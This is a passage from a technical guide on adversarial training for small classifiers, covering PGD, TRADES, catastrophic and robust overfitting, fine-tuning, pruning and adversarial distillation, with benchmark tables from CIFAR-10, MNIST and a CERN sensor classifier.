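    h = gradient of loss(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to theta
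    theta = theta - learning_rate * h
```

Each batch needs eleven gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one.

The weight update treats `delta` as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If a single change is the worst for the current weights, the gradient of the inner maximum equals the ordinary gradient computed at that change. The theorem doesn't cover a change computed for earlier weights, which may no longer be close to the worst. In the two-feature example, the stored point stopped being a threat as soon as the weights changed sign. Training on attacks computed for another network has a similar weakness. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that PGD still reliably fools networks trained on attacks from similar networks.

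### Attack steps, clean data and TRADES

More attack steps bring the program closer to the true inner maximum but take longer. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares 21 training methods on the same network, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, without extra data. The table shows five of its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each averaged over three runs. LIET and FGSM-RS-CS are refined versions of single-step training. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the finished model.

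| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (plain FGSM) | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| Single step (FGSM-RS-CS) | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 minutes |
| Single step (LIET) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. That is true against plain PGD, but the single-step methods also used weight averaging, so PGD with weight averaging (the last row) is the fairer comparison. No single-step method beat it on CIFAR-10, though the best came within half a point.

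The gap between single-step and multi-step training can grow with the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a similar 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, the single-step method N-FGSM scored 22.7% and ten-step PGD scored 23.8%. At 32/255, N-FGSM scored 0% and PGD scored 4.1%. Each training run is short for a classifier small enough for a microcontroller, so there is little reason to accept the risks of single-step training to save time.

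The maker can also mix clean data into training, so that the loss for each input becomes α ℓ(θ, *x*) + (1 − α) ℓ(θ, *x* + δ), where α is the weight on the clean input. Setting α to 0 gives the min-max objective. In the linear case, mixing roughly reduces the penalty on each unit of weight from ε to (1 − α)ε. With α at one half and a perturbation limit ε of 8/255, the model benefits from using a pixel when its average signal exceeds about 0.016 instead of 0.031. Using these weaker signals restores some clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

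TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles the balance differently. As Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, explain, it splits the errors under attack into two kinds. Natural errors are inputs that the model already gets wrong. Boundary errors are inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The loss has a term for each:

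ℓ(θ, *x*) + β max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( *p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + δ) )

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's list of class probabilities for *x*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the attacked input differ from those for the clean one, and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets the weight of robustness relative to accuracy, and 6 is a common choice for CIFAR-10.

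Suppose a two-class model gives a cat picture a 90% probability of being a cat, and the attack lowers this to 60%. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence term. A high β therefore makes training mainly reduce how much the attack changes the output, even when the original output is wrong.

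TRADES isn't always better than plain PGD training. Wang and Liu trained a ResNet-18 both ways. On CIFAR-10, TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.9% to 79.7%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered both, from 25.0% to 24.5% under attack and from 56.6% to 55.4% on clean images. β is therefore best tuned on the device's own task.

Wang and Liu also question whether steadier outputs are the right goal. In a network trained with PGD, successful attacks changed the raw class scores less than failed ones. The remaining errors therefore seem to come from where the decision boundary lies, and making the scores for clean and attacked images more alike may not remove them. Wang and Liu added a loss term that makes the scores change evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. With PGD training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.0% and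 slightly improved clean accuracy, but with TRADES it did not improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### From FGSM to the current best results

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM and trained on its examples. In 2017, Madry and colleagues adopted the min-max view and trained against PGD. They found that networks trained this way resisted multi-step attacks, which earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had not achieved. Much of the later progress has come from larger networks and more training data.

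RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by AutoAttack accuracy. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first result comes from *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing. The parameter counts are approximate.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Extra training images | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 267 million | Millions, computer-generated | 70.7% | *Auto-ART* |
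| WideResNet-34-10 | 2025 | 46 million | None | 55.8% | Wang and Liu |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2025 | 11 million | None | 51.0% | Wang and Liu |
| ResNet-18, PGD with weight averaging | 2026 | 11 million | None | 50.5% | Pan and Yao |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model that scored 70.7% fifth on the leaderboard. The top model uses a still larger design, WideResNet-94-16. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.8% on clean images for Swin-L, a network with nearly 200 million parameters.

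Pan and Yao warn that very large sets of generated images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the top scores. The lower rows are therefore a better guide to what the training method itself achieves, but they also come from large models. At 8 bits per weight, even the 11-million-parameter networks would take up more than a hundred times as much space as the 96 KB MLPerf Tiny classifier.

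### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy under multi-step attacks such as PGD drops to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, about a fifth of the way through training. In a repeat run with more frequent measurements, it fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well.

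FGSM's single large step works only if the loss rises fairly steadily in the direction of the gradient. Training can lower the FGSM loss by making the model robust, or by reshaping the loss surface so that this single step no longer raises the loss much, which is called gradient masking. Pan measured how well the training attack's direction agreed with PGD's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse, and from then on the program was in effect training on clean data.

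The training loss doesn't correct the collapse in robustness, because it hardly changes. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed version. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD attack fell by about three quarters.

After every epoch, a maker can check for the collapse by measuring accuracy on held-out data with no attack, under FGSM, and under PGD with at least ten steps. The warning sign is that PGD accuracy falls while the other two hold steady or rise. A weaker attack can miss the collapse completely. For example, accuracy under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the model collapsed.

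The most reliable remedy is to train with several attack steps. Single-step methods usually add a random start, use larger random noise, or penalise gradients that change direction between neighbouring points. These changes help, but not reliably. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. For ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, the standard deviation was 25 points. A maker who uses a single-step method should therefore train several copies and test each one.

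Pan proposes a low-overhead safeguard that uses the running average of the weights. If PGD accuracy on held-out data drops more than 8 points below its best, the program replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. An improved single-step method collapsed in two of four runs without this safeguard and in none of four with it. The protected runs averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four successes are weak evidence, and Pan notes that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

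The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed it by an epoch. By then the damage had partly affected the average, and the model finished at 7.9%. The safeguard did not work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights. In one run without the safeguard, the PGD score on held-out data stayed high after the model had lost its robustness on the test set. The finished model therefore needs a separate test with AutoAttack, regardless of its training curves.

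### Robust overfitting

Training with PGD largely avoids the sudden collapse but often leads to a slower decline called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test data peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising. The problem shows up as a widening gap between the two, but it may not show up in clean test accuracy.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the decline to training images that a given network can't learn to classify robustly. For each network design, they trained 60 models, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack at their best epochs. MobileNet-V2, which is designed for phones, had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, compared with 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

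Their explanation is that the network first learns the features that work for most pictures, after which those pictures change it little. The unlearnable ones still have a high loss, so they dominate the later updates. The network can reduce that loss only by memorising accidental details of each picture, which creates a sensitivity that an attacker can exploit on new pictures. Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network. They also tested it on ResNet-18 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training pictures with unlearnable ones, and the decline worsened as the share rose.

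The simplest remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on held-out data after every epoch and keep the weights from the best one. The held-out set shouldn't be too small. With 1,000 pictures and a robust accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a drop of 2 points between epochs could easily be chance. Weight averaging helps further. Pan and Yao kept the best epoch for every method, and PGD training with weight averaging still gained six points over plain PGD training.

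Softer labels can also help, since they reduce the pressure to fit the unlearnable pictures. In adversarial distillation, a robust teacher network supplies class probabilities for the smaller student to match. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. On average, the student's robust accuracy ended 7.2 points below its peak when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable pictures, but only 0.5 points below when the teacher was unsure about them. The student's final AutoAttack accuracy was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the unsure one. A teacher's own robustness is therefore a poor basis for choosing it.

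### Fine-tuning a finished model

A maker often already has a trained model. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from its weights and runs the same attack-and-update loop for a few epochs, usually with a lower learning rate.

*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) compared three epochs of fine-tuning with 20 epochs of adversarial training from scratch. The smallest model was an eight-layer network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the attack appears to have been 20-step PGD.

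| Eight-layer network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.9% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, then adversarial fine-tuning | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| The same, with 80% of the network pruned before fine-tuning | 83.9% | 76.7% |
| The same, with 8-bit quantisation before fine-tuning | 84.9% | 79.4% |

Three epochs gave most of the gain, but training from scratch was still better by 5 points under attack and 2.5 points on clean pictures. The figure for the quantised network is uncertain, because another table in the study lists its robust accuracy as 84.9%. The 84.9% is probably a copying error, since it is identical to the network's clean accuracy.

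The study's results on harder data are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, a quantised ResNet-18 reached 60.0% after fine-tuning, against 57.2% for an uncompressed one trained adversarially from scratch. No method in Pan and Yao's benchmark exceeded 57% under PGD with the same architecture, so the study's test may have been weaker or its network may have benefited from earlier training. A much larger WideResNet-50 also did about as well after fine-tuning as after full adversarial training. But the fully trained version scored only 16% or 20% on CIFAR-10, depending on which of the study's tables is right, even though the test used just two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Matching that weak baseline shows little about how fine-tuning compares with adversarial training done well.

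The time savings are clearer. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took about 14 minutes instead of 118, and compressing the model first reduced this to about 10 minutes.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues also show that later training can easily undo the defence. They fine-tuned a quantised, adversarially trained ResNet-18 on clean images only. Clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 4.0%. Any later training of a hardened model, such as on a customer's own data, therefore needs to include adversarial examples.

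Fine-tuning gave better results in a study of sensor data, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026). The study examined a classifier at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, that uses signals from two radiation sensors to detect whether a crystal is at the right angle to steer stray particles out of the beam. The network has two convolutional layers, and the dataset has 1,689 labelled stretches of signal, 296 of them for testing.

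The attacker could add a disturbance shared by both sensors and a smaller one to each sensor separately. The researchers based the medium budget on the noise in real recordings, setting it at 0.10 of each signal's standard deviation for the shared disturbance and 0.02 for the separate ones. The small budget was half the medium budget, and the large budget was double it. They fine-tuned the already trained model on fresh PGD examples and tested it with PGD.

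| Model | Clean accuracy | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 93.9% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% | 57.8% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.7 points at the small budget and 18.6 at the large one, or 14 and 55 of the 296 test samples. These gains are much harder to attribute to chance than the 0.4-point rise in clean accuracy, which is a single sample. It is safer to conclude only that clean accuracy did not fall. Fink and colleagues also report that fine-tuning worked better than full adversarial training on their data, but they give no figures.

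The attack has to pass through the same preprocessing as the real signal. The CERN system rescales each stretch of signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then pads it with zeros to a fixed length. An attack applied after these steps can create inputs that no sensor signal could produce, for example by altering the padding. Robust accuracy measured 9.5% under one such attack, but 76.7% when the researchers checked the attack's examples against the real system and the threat model. Training on those examples would have used much of the small network's capacity on impossible inputs. The researchers avoided this by including the preprocessing in the model during the attack, so that the gradient passed through it. Makers of keyword spotters and vibration sensors can use the same method.

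Fink and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning worked as data augmentation, adding altered copies of scarce training data. With fewer than 1,400 samples left for training, an ordinary network can easily rely on accidental details of the recordings. Adversarial fine-tuning gives it a new, correctly labelled variant of every sample in each epoch, targeting the details it currently relies on most. This can offset the accuracy usually lost in adversarial training. A large dataset already contains enough natural variation for ordinary training, so adversarial training is more likely to reduce accuracy. Starting from a finished model may also help, since the network has already learned the basic task and needs fewer epochs in which it could overfit.

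The study did not test this explanation, and another is possible. At the chosen budget, the disturbances resembled real sensor noise, so the model may simply have been trained on conditions that also occur in clean recordings. Fine-tuning a second copy with random noise of the same size would help to separate the two explanations. If that copy kept its clean accuracy equally well, ordinary noise would explain the retained accuracy, and any remaining difference in robust accuracy would be due to the attacks.

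## Making a very small network robust

The CERN classifier became more robust despite its small size, but its task was simple and the attack resembled ordinary sensor noise. On harder tasks, adversarial training can fail completely even if the network learns well from unaltered data. If the size limit is fixed, developers can train a larger network and prune it, move weights from some layers to others, or train the small network to match a robust larger one.

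### Why robustness needs capacity

A network's capacity is the range of decision boundaries it can represent, and it usually grows with the number of weights. In ordinary training, the boundary only has to put each training input on the correct side. Adversarial training also requires it to put every point the attacker can reach from that input on the correct side. Under an L∞ budget, these points form a box around the input.

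Suppose a classifier with two features has positive examples at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and a negative one at (2, 0.8). A straight line can separate them. The second feature minus the first is 0 for both positive points and −1.2 for the negative one, so a threshold of −0.5 on this difference works.

If the attacker can move each feature by up to 0.5, the positive points can move to (0.1, −0.1) and (2.1, 1.9), and the negative one to (1.5, 1.3), which lies on the straight line between them. A linear classifier that labels both ends of a line positive also labels everything in between positive, so no linear classifier can resist this attacker. But the three boxes of points the attacker can reach don't overlap, and a boundary with a corner separates them. It labels an input negative if the first feature is above 1 and the second is below 1.4. This rule needs two thresholds, while one was enough for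 the original points.

Some inputs need more of this extra capacity than others. Lee and Chung counted the CIFAR-10 training images that MobileNet-V2 never learned robustly, and found that the much larger WideResNet-34-10 could learn most of them.

### The same network at five widths

In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran the clearest controlled test of how network capacity affects robustness. They trained one network design at five widths, using both ordinary and adversarial training at each width. They also trained wide versions adversarially while pruning them to the narrower widths.

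Their network for MNIST digits has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The convolutional layers have two and four filters (small pattern detectors) at width 1, and 32 and 64 at width 16. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because the weights connect units in adjacent layers and both layers double in size. The attack was 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. This budget is nearly ten times 8/255, but it is common for MNIST because the images are almost black and white. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The approximate weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

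| Width | Weights | Ordinary training | Adversarial training from scratch | Best result from pruning a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,500 | 98.25% / 0% | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.31% / 92.16% |
| 2 | 52,000 | 98.72% / 0% | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.31% / 93.93% |
| 4 | 0.2 million | 99.07% / 0% | 98.15% / 91.38% | 98.87% / 94.77% |
| 8 | 0.8 million | 99.20% / 0% | 98.85% / 93.51% | 99.01% / 95.44% |
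| 16 | 3.3 million | 99.31% / 0% | 99.02% / 94.65% | – |

After adversarial training, the two smallest networks answered "1" for every picture, although with ordinary training they had classified more than 98% of the digits correctly. Answering "1" every time scores 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. The clean and robust scores are the same because an attack can't change a constant answer.

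Pruning gave a very different result at the same size. A network trained adversarially at width 4 and then pruned to width 1 scored 96.22% on clean digits and 89.41% under attack. Starting from width 8 was better, as the table shows, but starting from width 16 was slightly worse than starting from width 4 (96.19% and 87.79%). Starting from width 2 failed, as training at width 2 had.

The pruning results of Ye and colleagues suggest that their smallest network failed to become robust because training from a random start usually doesn't find a robust set of weights. Such a set exists, since the pruned network is robust and has the same size and shape, with 13,500 weights. Ye and colleagues instead conclude that the smallest network lacks the capacity for strong robustness.

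A further experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Ye and colleagues adversarially trained the smallest network with seven ways of setting the initial weights and three optimisers, with ten runs of each combination. In 19 of the 21 combinations, the average was exactly 11.35%, the score for a constant answer. In one of the other two, only one run succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust. If the nine failures each scored 11.35%, the successful run must have reached about 94.7% and 88.1%, close to the network pruned from width 4. The last combination averaged 78.86% and 70.47%, so at least eight of its ten runs must have scored above 11.35%. Ye and colleagues compare these averages with the pruned network and find them much worse, but a maker needs only one good run, and a network this small trains quickly.

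Small networks get stuck giving every input the same answer, probably because the perturbation budget is large. Early in training, a small network has only a few crude features, and the attacker can reverse all of them. Relying on any of them then raises the loss, so ignoring the input temporarily gives a lower loss.

On CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD at 8/255, the failure was only partial. The network was a ResNet-18 at its full width of 16 and at four narrower widths. At width 1, each layer has one sixteenth as many filters as usual.

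| Width | Weights | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training from scratch | Pruned from double the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 84.23% | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.53% / 37.90% |
| 2 | 0.18 million | 87.05% | 71.16% / 42.45% | 73.21% / 43.14% |
| 4 | 0.7 million | 91.93% | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.12% / 45.49% |
| 8 | 2.8 million | 93.11% | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 16 | 11 million | 94.80% | 82.71% / 49.31% | – |

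Adversarial training from scratch lowered clean accuracy by 27 points at the smallest width and by 12 at the largest. Pruning reduced the loss at the smallest width to about 20 points. It also raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points there, but by less than one point at width 2. Starting from more than double the width made no difference at the smallest width, where robust accuracy stayed between 37.8% and 38.0% for every starting width.

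Size alone doesn't determine whether training collapses. Ye and colleagues also tried LeNet, an older and simpler design, on CIFAR-10. The smallest version has about 62,000 weights, more than the smallest ResNet, yet its accuracy after adversarial training was 10%, the same as guessing. The ResNets used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training and usually makes training more stable. Ye and colleagues don't mention using it in the LeNets. A maker whose small network collapses could therefore try changing the design before adding weights.

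All these robust scores are probably a little high. The attack was PGD, and a stronger attack might lower them. The researchers also used the test images to choose which version of each model to report, taking the point in training where its average loss on those images was lowest. Both problems affect every column, so the comparisons are more reliable than the individual figures.

### Pruning during adversarial training

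Pruning a finished robust network by setting its smallest weights to zero doesn't work well, because adversarial training leaves fewer weights near zero than ordinary training does. When Ye and colleagues pruned their robust ResNets this way without further training, almost all of them fell to 10% accuracy.

Their method prunes gradually instead. It uses ADMM, an optimisation technique that splits a hard problem into two easier ones and alternates between them. For each layer, the program keeps the weights θ, a pruned copy *z* and a running total *u* of the differences between them. It repeats four steps:

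1. **Attack.** It computes PGD examples against the current weights θ, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. **Update the weights.** It adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked batch plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖θ − *z* + *u*‖², which pulls θ towards the pruned copy. The constant ρ sets how hard it pulls.
3. **Prune the copy.** It adds *u* to θ, ranks the layer's filters by the sum of their squared weights, and keeps the largest ones up to the permitted number. The result, with all the other filters set to zero, is the new *z*.
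4. **Record the difference.** It adds the remaining gap between θ and *z* to *u*, so a gap that persists leads to a stronger pull.

Suppose a layer has four filters with sums of squares of 9, 4, 0.5 and 0.1, and may keep two. The copy keeps the first two, and the penalty starts shrinking the others. If the third filter matters for resisting the attack, training on the attacked batches increases its weights again, and its sum of squares can exceed the second filter's in a later round. The program therefore chooses which filters to keep while it can still measure their effect on robustness. At the end, it deletes the filters that are zero in *z* and adjusts the remaining weights with a final period of adversarial training.

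A simpler procedure may be enough for moderate pruning. Ye and colleagues also pruned finished robust ResNets in one step and then retrained them adversarially. Pruning from width 2 to width 1 this way gave 64.39% clean and 38.05% robust accuracy, about the same as ADMM. Pruning from width 16 to width 1 gave 60.26% and 36.18%, against 64.17% and 37.99% with ADMM. For the smallest ResNet, starting at double the width worked as well as any other starting width, so a maker can begin there and skip ADMM. A wider start is still worth trying for other networks. ADMM pruning to width 4 gave 47.2% robust accuracy from width 16, against 45.5% from width 8, and the smallest LeNet also did better from width 4 than from width 2.

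The method can also remove individual weights instead of whole filters, which preserved accuracy better in the 2019 tests. However, this leaves a full-sized network with many zeros, whereas removing filters leaves an ordinary smaller network that any chip can run. The zeros save storage only if the device records the position of each remaining weight, and they save time only with suitable hardware or software.

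### The 2019 conclusions under AutoAttack

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and re-tested those with usable code under AutoAttack at 8/255. The benchmark lists Ye and colleagues' method as RADMM. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results after 99% of individual weights were removed, with clean accuracy first.

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
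|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 71.2% / 37.2% | 57.7% / 31.3% |
| RobustBird | 69.4% / 37.1% | 67.9% / 37.5% |
| FlyingBird | 75.4% / 42.0% | 72.5% / 40.5% |
| HARP | 83.1% / 45.5% | 79.4% / 42.0% |

The first 2019 conclusion was that a small network trained from scratch can't be both robust and accurate, even with starting weights inherited from a large one. RobustBird is evidence against the general claim. It briefly trains a large network, only to choose which weights to keep, and then trains just those weights from their original starting values. It matched RADMM on ResNet-18 and beat it by six points on VGG16.

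RADMM's weaker results may come partly from pruning every layer by the same proportion. HARP and FlyingBird find a separate proportion for each layer, and they were the only methods to stay above 40% on both networks. Much simpler methods also improve when the proportion varies by layer. On ResNet-18, removing the same proportion of the smallest weights from every layer gave 30.0% robust accuracy. LAMP, a rule that sets each layer's proportion with almost no extra computation, raised this to 37.0%, about the same as RADMM.

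The benchmark mostly confirms that removing single weights does less harm than removing whole filters. The one exception on CIFAR-10 at 90% pruning was TwinRep, which represents each weight as a product of two numbers during training. Its ResNet-18 had 78.4% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy with whole filters removed, slightly better than with single weights removed.

Piras and colleagues also found that many earlier robustness figures were too high. For RADMM, the published PGD results exceeded the new AutoAttack results by 1.7 to 5.1 points, even though some of the published figures came from more heavily pruned networks. The small ResNets in the 2019 tables would probably also lose a few points if tested with AutoAttack.

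The most encouraging results in the benchmark don't transfer directly to a 96 KB classifier. Pruning 99% of ResNet-18's 11 million weights leaves about 110,000, which looks close to microcontroller size, but the device also has to store their positions, and the intermediate results are as large as before. One early layer of a full-width ResNet-18 produces 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 64 KB at 8 bits, and the chip has to hold at least a layer's input and output at the same time. Filter pruning avoids this problem, but at 90% it leaves around a million weights.

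### Where the weights go

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested whether robustness depends on where a network's weights are as well as how many it has, in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They started with WideResNet-34-10, whose layers form three stages. The early stages process large, detailed maps of the image, while the last stage processes small, abstract ones. They trained all the networks with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested them with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

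They first tried 125 combinations of depths for the network's three stages. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy differed by up to six percentage points. The standard design, with 46 million weights, ranked 45th. The five best networks all had a much shallower last stage. The top one reached 54.0% robust accuracy with 22 million weights, compared with 51.4% for the standard design.

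Narrowing the last stage was even more efficient. With that stage at 40% of its usual width, the network had 17 million weights and scored 54.3%, against 52.0% at full width. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 87.0% and 87.1%. Making either of the first two stages shallower or moderately narrower lowered robustness. The same standard network scored 51.4% in one series and 52.0% in the other, so differences of half a point mean little here. The gain of more than two points from narrowing the last stage is less likely to be due to chance.

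Huang and colleagues explain the result with the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. They prove that an upper limit on this constant rises with width and depth, so extra layers can make a network more sensitive even as they add capacity. But the proof assumes random weights, and an upper limit doesn't show how sensitive a network actually is, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

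The smallest network in the width tests had 12.7 million weights, more than a hundred times what a 96 KB model can hold. A tiny ResNet also has most of its weights in its last stage, so the same change is easy to try, but it can make the model slower and use more memory on a microcontroller. In this design, the chip applies each first-stage weight at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions and each last-stage weight at 8 × 8 = 64. Moving a weight from the last stage to the first keeps the file the same size but requires 16 times as much arithmetic for that weight. Widening the first stage also enlarges the biggest intermediate results. A maker therefore needs to check speed and working memory as well as the parameter count.

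### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation adds no weights to the device's model, because the maker needs the large teacher network only while training the small student. A training step usually goes as follows:

1. The program computes an attack against the student's current weights.
2. The teacher gives its class probabilities for the clean picture, the attacked one or both, depending on the method.
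3. The program updates the student so that its probabilities for the attacked picture move closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

One common loss combines the correct label with the teacher's output:

α ℓ(θ, *x*) + (1 − α) τ² KL( *q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + δ) )

Here *q* is the teacher's probabilities, *p* is the student's, and δ is the change the attack makes. As in TRADES, KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The weight α balances the terms. The temperature τ divides the raw class scores before the networks convert them to probabilities, so a higher τ makes both outputs less certain.

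A teacher helps mainly because its outputs are less absolute than labels. Suppose the student gives an attacked cat picture a 30% probability of being a cat, 60% of being a dog and 10% of being something else. At a temperature of 1, the size of the update to each class score equals the gap between the target and the student's probability. The gap for cat is 0.7 with the label "cat", but only 0.3 with a teacher that outputs 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% other. The smaller update makes the student less likely to memorise accidental details of a picture it can't classify robustly.

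Two 2026 papers from one group give comparable AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CGARD, which finds two altered versions of each picture within the budget. The first attacks the student, and the second keeps the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the original. CGARD then trains the student so that its output on the first version matches the teacher's outputs on both altered versions.

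*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sends information in both directions between teacher and student. After a normal round of distillation, the student's outputs are used to refine the teacher for 20 epochs, and the refined teacher then trains the student for another 30. CARD is added to an existing method, which in the table is AdaAD combined with IGDM. AdaAD looks for inputs on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most, and IGDM also transfers information about the teacher's gradients. RSLAD, an earlier method, uses the teacher's probabilities in place of labels throughout. In every case the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the data set was CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

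| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNet-V2, clean | MobileNet-V2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no teacher | 82.5% | 48.0% | 80.0% | 45.1% |
| RSLAD | 83.0% | 51.5% | 83.1% | 50.3% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 83.8% | 52.7% | 81.5% | 50.3% |
| CGARD | 83.0% | 52.5% | 82.2% | 50.9% |
| CARD on AdaAD with IGDM | 84.1% | 53.1% | 81.7% | 50.4% |

All four distillation methods beat PGD training without a teacher by 3 to 6 points under AutoAttack, and none lowered clean accuracy. The benefit was slightly larger for MobileNet-V2, the smaller student. However, in Pan and Yao's benchmark, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and weight averaging reached 50.5% without a teacher. Against that stronger baseline, the largest gain here would be less than three points. There is no matching figure for MobileNet-V2.

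The differences between distillation methods are much smaller. With 10,000 test pictures, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a point, before counting variation between training runs. CGARD beat the best earlier method in its own comparison by 0.4 points on ResNet-18 and 0.6 on MobileNet-V2. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one cycle of CARD added between 0.03 and 0.85 points. With a different teacher, it raised MobileNet-V2's AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.7. A second cycle on ResNet-18 changed robust accuracy by about 0.1 points or less. These refinements are hardly worth the extra training for a maker until the simpler methods are working.

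Some methods add a second, non-robust teacher to preserve clean accuracy. *CIARD* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures, but the result depends on the attack. Its MobileNet-V2 scored 89.5% on clean pictures, 6.3 points more than with RSLAD, but only 47.7% under 20-step PGD, 5.6 points less than with RSLAD. The paper's main summary measure, the average of clean and robust accuracy, still rose slightly, which obscured the loss of robustness. The method could still be a good choice for a device that rarely faces attacks, provided its maker knows how much robustness it gives up.

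### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested whether the most robust teacher available is the best choice, using teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows four of them, each used to train a ResNet-18 student with RSLAD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how far the student's PGD accuracy fell from its best epoch to its last, and the share of training pictures on which attacks transfer from student to teacher.

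| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's fall from its peak | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points | 68% |
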